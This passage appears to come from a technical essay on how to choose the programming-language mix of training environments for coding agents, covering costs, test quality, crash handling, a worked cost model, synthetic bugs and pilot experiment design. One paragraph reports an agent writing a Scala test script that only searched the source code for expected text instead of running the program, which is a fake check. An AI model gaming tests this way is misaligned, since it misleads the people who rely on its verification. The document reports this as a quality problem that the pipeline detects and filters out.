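- *GLM-5* (2026), from the Chinese lab Z.ai, gives over 10,000 environments in Python, Java, Go, C, C++, JavaScript, TypeScript, PHP and Ruby. Rust is not on the list.

Totals like these give little information about the mix of languages. MiniMax's figures would be accurate even if it had 190,000 Python environments and only 1,000 in each of ten other languages. MiniMax probably didn't do this, but its announcement doesn't rule it out.

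The mix of languages a model trains on can differ from the mix across all its environments, because developers filter the tasks and may use some more often than others. For its reinforcement learning on software tasks, Qwen3-Coder-Next used the team's own environments and two public Python-only sets, SWE-Gym and the first SWE-rebench. The share of Python at that stage could therefore be much higher than in the 800,000 tasks. *Doing More with Less Tokens* is unusual in reporting the mix for an actual training run, in which 352 of the 640 tasks (55%) were in Python.

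The leading closed labs, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, disclose even less. They publish benchmark scores, but not how many environments they have in each language, how often training uses them, or how other mixes performed. A high Rust score from one of their models could come from Rust environments, Rust code in pretraining, or general ability, so other teams can't infer from the score which mix to use.

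### Costs, noise and real use

How hard it is to build tasks in a given language depends heavily on the pipeline. SWE-rebench V2 produced about 30 times as many tasks per pull request in Python as in C++. The SWE-Universe agent needs only about 1.5 times as many attempts per finished environment in C and C++ as in Python. It sets up every pull request separately, and it can write a new test if the developers' tests are hard to run. EnvPilot succeeded on 10 of 18 C and C++ projects, compared with 11 of 13 in both Java and Go. But it also succeeded on only 4 of 11 Python projects, so these samples are too small to support firm conclusions.

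Environments that are easy to produce can have bad tests. While building an environment for a Scala bug, the *SWE-Universe* agent wrote a test script that searched the source code for the expected text and never ran the program. The model that powers the agent also checks each script and rejects any that don't run the code. When Claude Opus 4.5 built the environments, its success rate was 85.0% counting those with fake tests and 77.8% excluding them.

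A team should therefore compare prices per useful task. If an environment costs *c*, a share *s* of environments have sound tests, and a share *m* of those give a mix of successes and failures during training, then

$$c_{\text{useful}} = \frac{c}{s\,m}$$

Suppose a C++ environment costs five times as much as a Python one, and that C++ has *s* = 0.6 and *m* = 0.5, while Python has *s* = 0.8 and *m* = 0.75. A useful C++ task then costs ten times as much as a useful Python task.

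Environment crashes can also change the mix during training. *GLM-5* discards attempts that fail because the environment crashed. If more than half of the attempts at a task remain, it repeats some of them to replace the discarded ones. Otherwise, it drops the task from that round. With eight attempts per task and an independent 40% chance that each one crashes, it would drop about 41% of the tasks. If C++ environments crash more often than Python ones, the model will get less C++ practice than the number of environments suggests.

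The mix should also depend on which languages users write. *SWE-Universe* says its mix largely mirrors open-source development, but a company's private code may have a very different mix. A team whose users mostly write C# would probably want more than 3% of its environments in C#.

Training on more languages could make the agent worse in some of them. The clearest harm so far came from training small models on short problems in a single language, such as Lua. In Ahmad and colleagues' larger experiment on repositories, adding eight languages to Python didn't lower the Python score. A broad mix may therefore be safer than adding a lot of training data in one new language.

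### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A team's budget would pay for 20,000 Python environments. Half of its users' work is in Python and half is in one other language. A Go environment costs twice as much as a Python one, and a C++ environment costs five times as much. Practice in *n* environments raises a score by

$$h(n) = 5\log_2\left(1+\frac{n}{1000}\right)$$

points. The first 5 points take 1,000 environments, the next 5 take 2,000 more, and the 5 after that take another 4,000.

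A share τ of what the agent learns is useful in both languages, and the rest helps only in the language it practiced. With *P* Python environments and *R* in the other language, the gains are

$$\text{Python: } \tau h(P+R) + (1-\tau)h(P), \qquad \text{other: } \tau h(P+R) + (1-\tau)h(R)$$

If the team buys only Python, the other language gains τ times as much as Python does, as defined earlier. The table shows which purchases give the highest average of the two gains.

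| Transfer | If the other language is Go | If the other language is C++ |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (τ = 0.2) | 11,500 Python, 4,300 Go | 14,000 Python, 1,200 C++ |
| Medium (τ = 0.5) | 13,900 Python, 3,100 Go | 17,700 Python, 460 C++ |
| Strong (τ = 0.8) | 18,000 Python, 1,000 Go | 20,000 Python, no C++ |

Go is worth buying in every row of the table. When transfer is weak, 30% of the money goes to C++, but above τ = 2/3 the team does better buying only Python.

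The value of τ is uncertain. Python training produced about 41% of the full mix's gain in one repository experiment, and from 25% to 90% in another, depending on the search tool. In this example, planning for strong transfer when it is weak loses 0.9 points of the average gain, and the opposite mistake loses 1.2. Buying 460 C++ environments loses only about 0.3 points in either case. A team that doesn't know τ could sensibly start with a small purchase like this, and training on those environments would also help measure τ.

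The best mix depends as much on the size of the budget as on how well Python training transfers to C++. With a tenth of the budget, the team should buy no C++ environments even if nothing transfers, because more Python training still brings large gains. It should buy about 4,000 C++ environments if the budget is ten times larger, even if transfer is strong.

The best mix also depends on how much of the users' work is in each language. With the original budget and weak transfer, C++ environments are worth buying only if C++ makes up more than about 23% of that work. Under these assumptions, the team would buy no training environments for a rarely used language whose environments are expensive to build, though it would still need some to test the agent. With several languages, the team can keep buying whichever environment adds the most points per dollar, with points weighted by the language's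 share of the users' work.

### Cheaper substitutes

Some kinds of training data are much easier to produce than a full environment, and a few don't require the project to build. *GLM-5* used about 10 million pairs of issues and pull requests as training text, roughly a thousand times its number of environments. Such text can include C++ projects that no pipeline manages to compile. But the pairs show the model only the finished change, and *GLM-5* doesn't report a training run without them, so it's unclear how much they helped.

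There is better evidence for training on trajectories in which the teacher reads and edits files without running the project. In SWE-HERO, adding Python trajectories of this kind raised scores in other languages, but the finished model still gained little from running code in those languages. A team could collect similar trajectories from C++ or Rust projects, but no one seems to have published a test of that.

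Ahmad and colleagues describe another approach, SWE-World, in which a trained model replaces the environment and predicts the feedback. For C++, the model would have to predict which library is missing or which line won't compile, and if it were wrong, the agent would learn from false feedback.

Synthetic bugs need a working environment, but one environment can supply many tasks. In the duration library, a program could change `"m": 60` to `"m": 6`. An existing test for "2m" would then fail, and undoing the change would make it pass. The Qwen team made its 800,000 tasks this way, using fixed rules and models to change the code. It kept a bug only if existing tests failed and restoring the original code made them pass. A model then wrote the issue, and the team removed the test files that would reveal the bug.

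Using synthetic bugs should avoid some of the grading problems in Go and Rust, because the tests were written for existing code and rarely need a new function whose name the agent has to guess. But synthetic bugs don't add new projects, so a team with three C++ repositories would still have only three.

Artificial bugs may also be less useful than real ones. In the controlled Python comparison in *Immersion in the GitHub Universe*, SWE-smith's artificial bugs gave slightly worse results than real tasks. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* warns that heavy use of synthetic data can make a model too specialized and its answers less varied, and says such data was kept to a minimum in the stage before fine-tuning. Qwen3-Coder-Next does well in many languages, but the report doesn't compare it with a version trained without the synthetic bugs.

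Some newer methods try to make the bugs more realistic. *MEnvAgent* (2026) describes SWE-Synth, which has agents imitate how people debug, and SWE-Mirror, which recreates real GitHub issues inside existing containers. A model trained with SWE-Mirror scored 52.2% on SWE-bench Verified, but that benchmark covers only Python, so the score doesn't show whether the method works for other languages.

Translating the large supply of Python bugs could provide training tasks in other languages. In *Parallel-SFT*, fine-tuning on short programs for the same problems in eight languages improved transfer. Whole repositories are harder to translate. *Large Language Models for Multilingual Code Intelligence* (2026) reports that models have more difficulty translating into languages with strict type systems than into Python, so moving Python tasks into Rust or Java is the harder direction. There is no published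 evidence yet that training on translated repositories improves an agent.

### Testing a mix before buying more

Badertdinov and colleagues released SWE-rebench V2 for training, but they didn't run a reinforcement learning experiment with it because that would have needed much more infrastructure. A smaller pilot can still show whether adding a language to the training mix is worth the resources it takes.

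1. Hold out at least one whole language, along with its close relatives. An agent that has trained on JavaScript is not new to TypeScript, and the same goes for C and C++. Some tests of this kind need no new training. GLM-5's environments include no Rust, for example, so Z.ai could simply publish the model's Rust scores.
2. Hold out repositories in the training languages too, including forks. Valkey began as a copy of Redis, so a model that trains on one shouldn't be tested on the other.
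3. Train three copies of the model with the same number of tasks and attempts. One gets only Python, one gets the full mix, and one gets the mix with the held-out language replaced by more tasks in the others. Comparing the last two shows what practice in that language adds. Comparing the first and third shows whether variety helps in a language the agent has never practiced.
4. Report every language separately, with the number of tasks, and decide in advance how large a drop in any language is acceptable. An average can hide a 4-point gain in Python and an 8-point loss in PHP. If two copies get different results on a fifth of 400 Rust tasks, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 2.2 points. Repeat the training as well.
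5. Use the same scaffold for every copy and language. Qwen3-Coder-Next scored about 71% on SWE-bench Verified in three scaffolds. On SWE-bench Multilingual, it scored 64.3% in OpenHands, 62.8% in SWE-agent and 56.2% in mini-SWE-agent. Its language gap was therefore 7 points in one scaffold and 15 in another, a difference that could easily hide the effect of a new training mix.
6. Balance the scaffolds in the training data as well. The Qwen team found that training on one scaffold's trajectories transferred poorly to others. If all the Rust trajectories come from OpenHands and all the Python ones from SWE-agent, a weak Rust score could come from either the language or the scaffold.
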